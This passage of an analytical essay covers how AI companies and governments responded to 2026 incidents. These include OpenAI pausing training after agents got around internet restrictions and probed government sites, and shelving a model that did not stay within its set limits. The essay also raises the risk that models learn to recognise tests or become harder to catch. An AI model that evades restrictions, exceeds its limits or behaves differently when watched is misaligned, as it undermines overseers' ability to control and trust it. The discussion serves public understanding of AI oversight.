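OpenAI responded much more strongly once the harm was public. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the broader pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked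 it to incidents from the summer. Either way, Edelman was right that visible failures can lead a company to accept a costly delay.

OpenAI also acted on a warning from its own tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. This is some of the best evidence that companies won't always explain away an unclear sign. But if OpenAI trains the model until it passes the same tests, outsiders will have to work out whether it has learned to stay within its limits or only to recognise when it is being tested.

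The heads of AI companies drew different conclusions from the same events. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the speed of AI progress. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that a few days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his own company had delayed a model. Both men presumably know far more about AI than most people, but both also have a lot of money at stake, so their disagreement may reflect competition as much as unclear evidence.

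Governments have so far asked for little that they can enforce. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). New York's RAISE Act, a binding law on the most advanced AI, doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the state finalized it before the summer's incidents. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

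In these 2026 cases, the companies acted despite ambiguous evidence, but the failures were visible and the companies could still stop their systems. Their responses don't show what would happen if the failures were better hidden or if stopping meant giving up most of the economy's workers. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. If it judges those safeguards mainly by whether its agents stop setting off alarms, it could become confident even if the agents are still misbehaving and have only become harder to catch.
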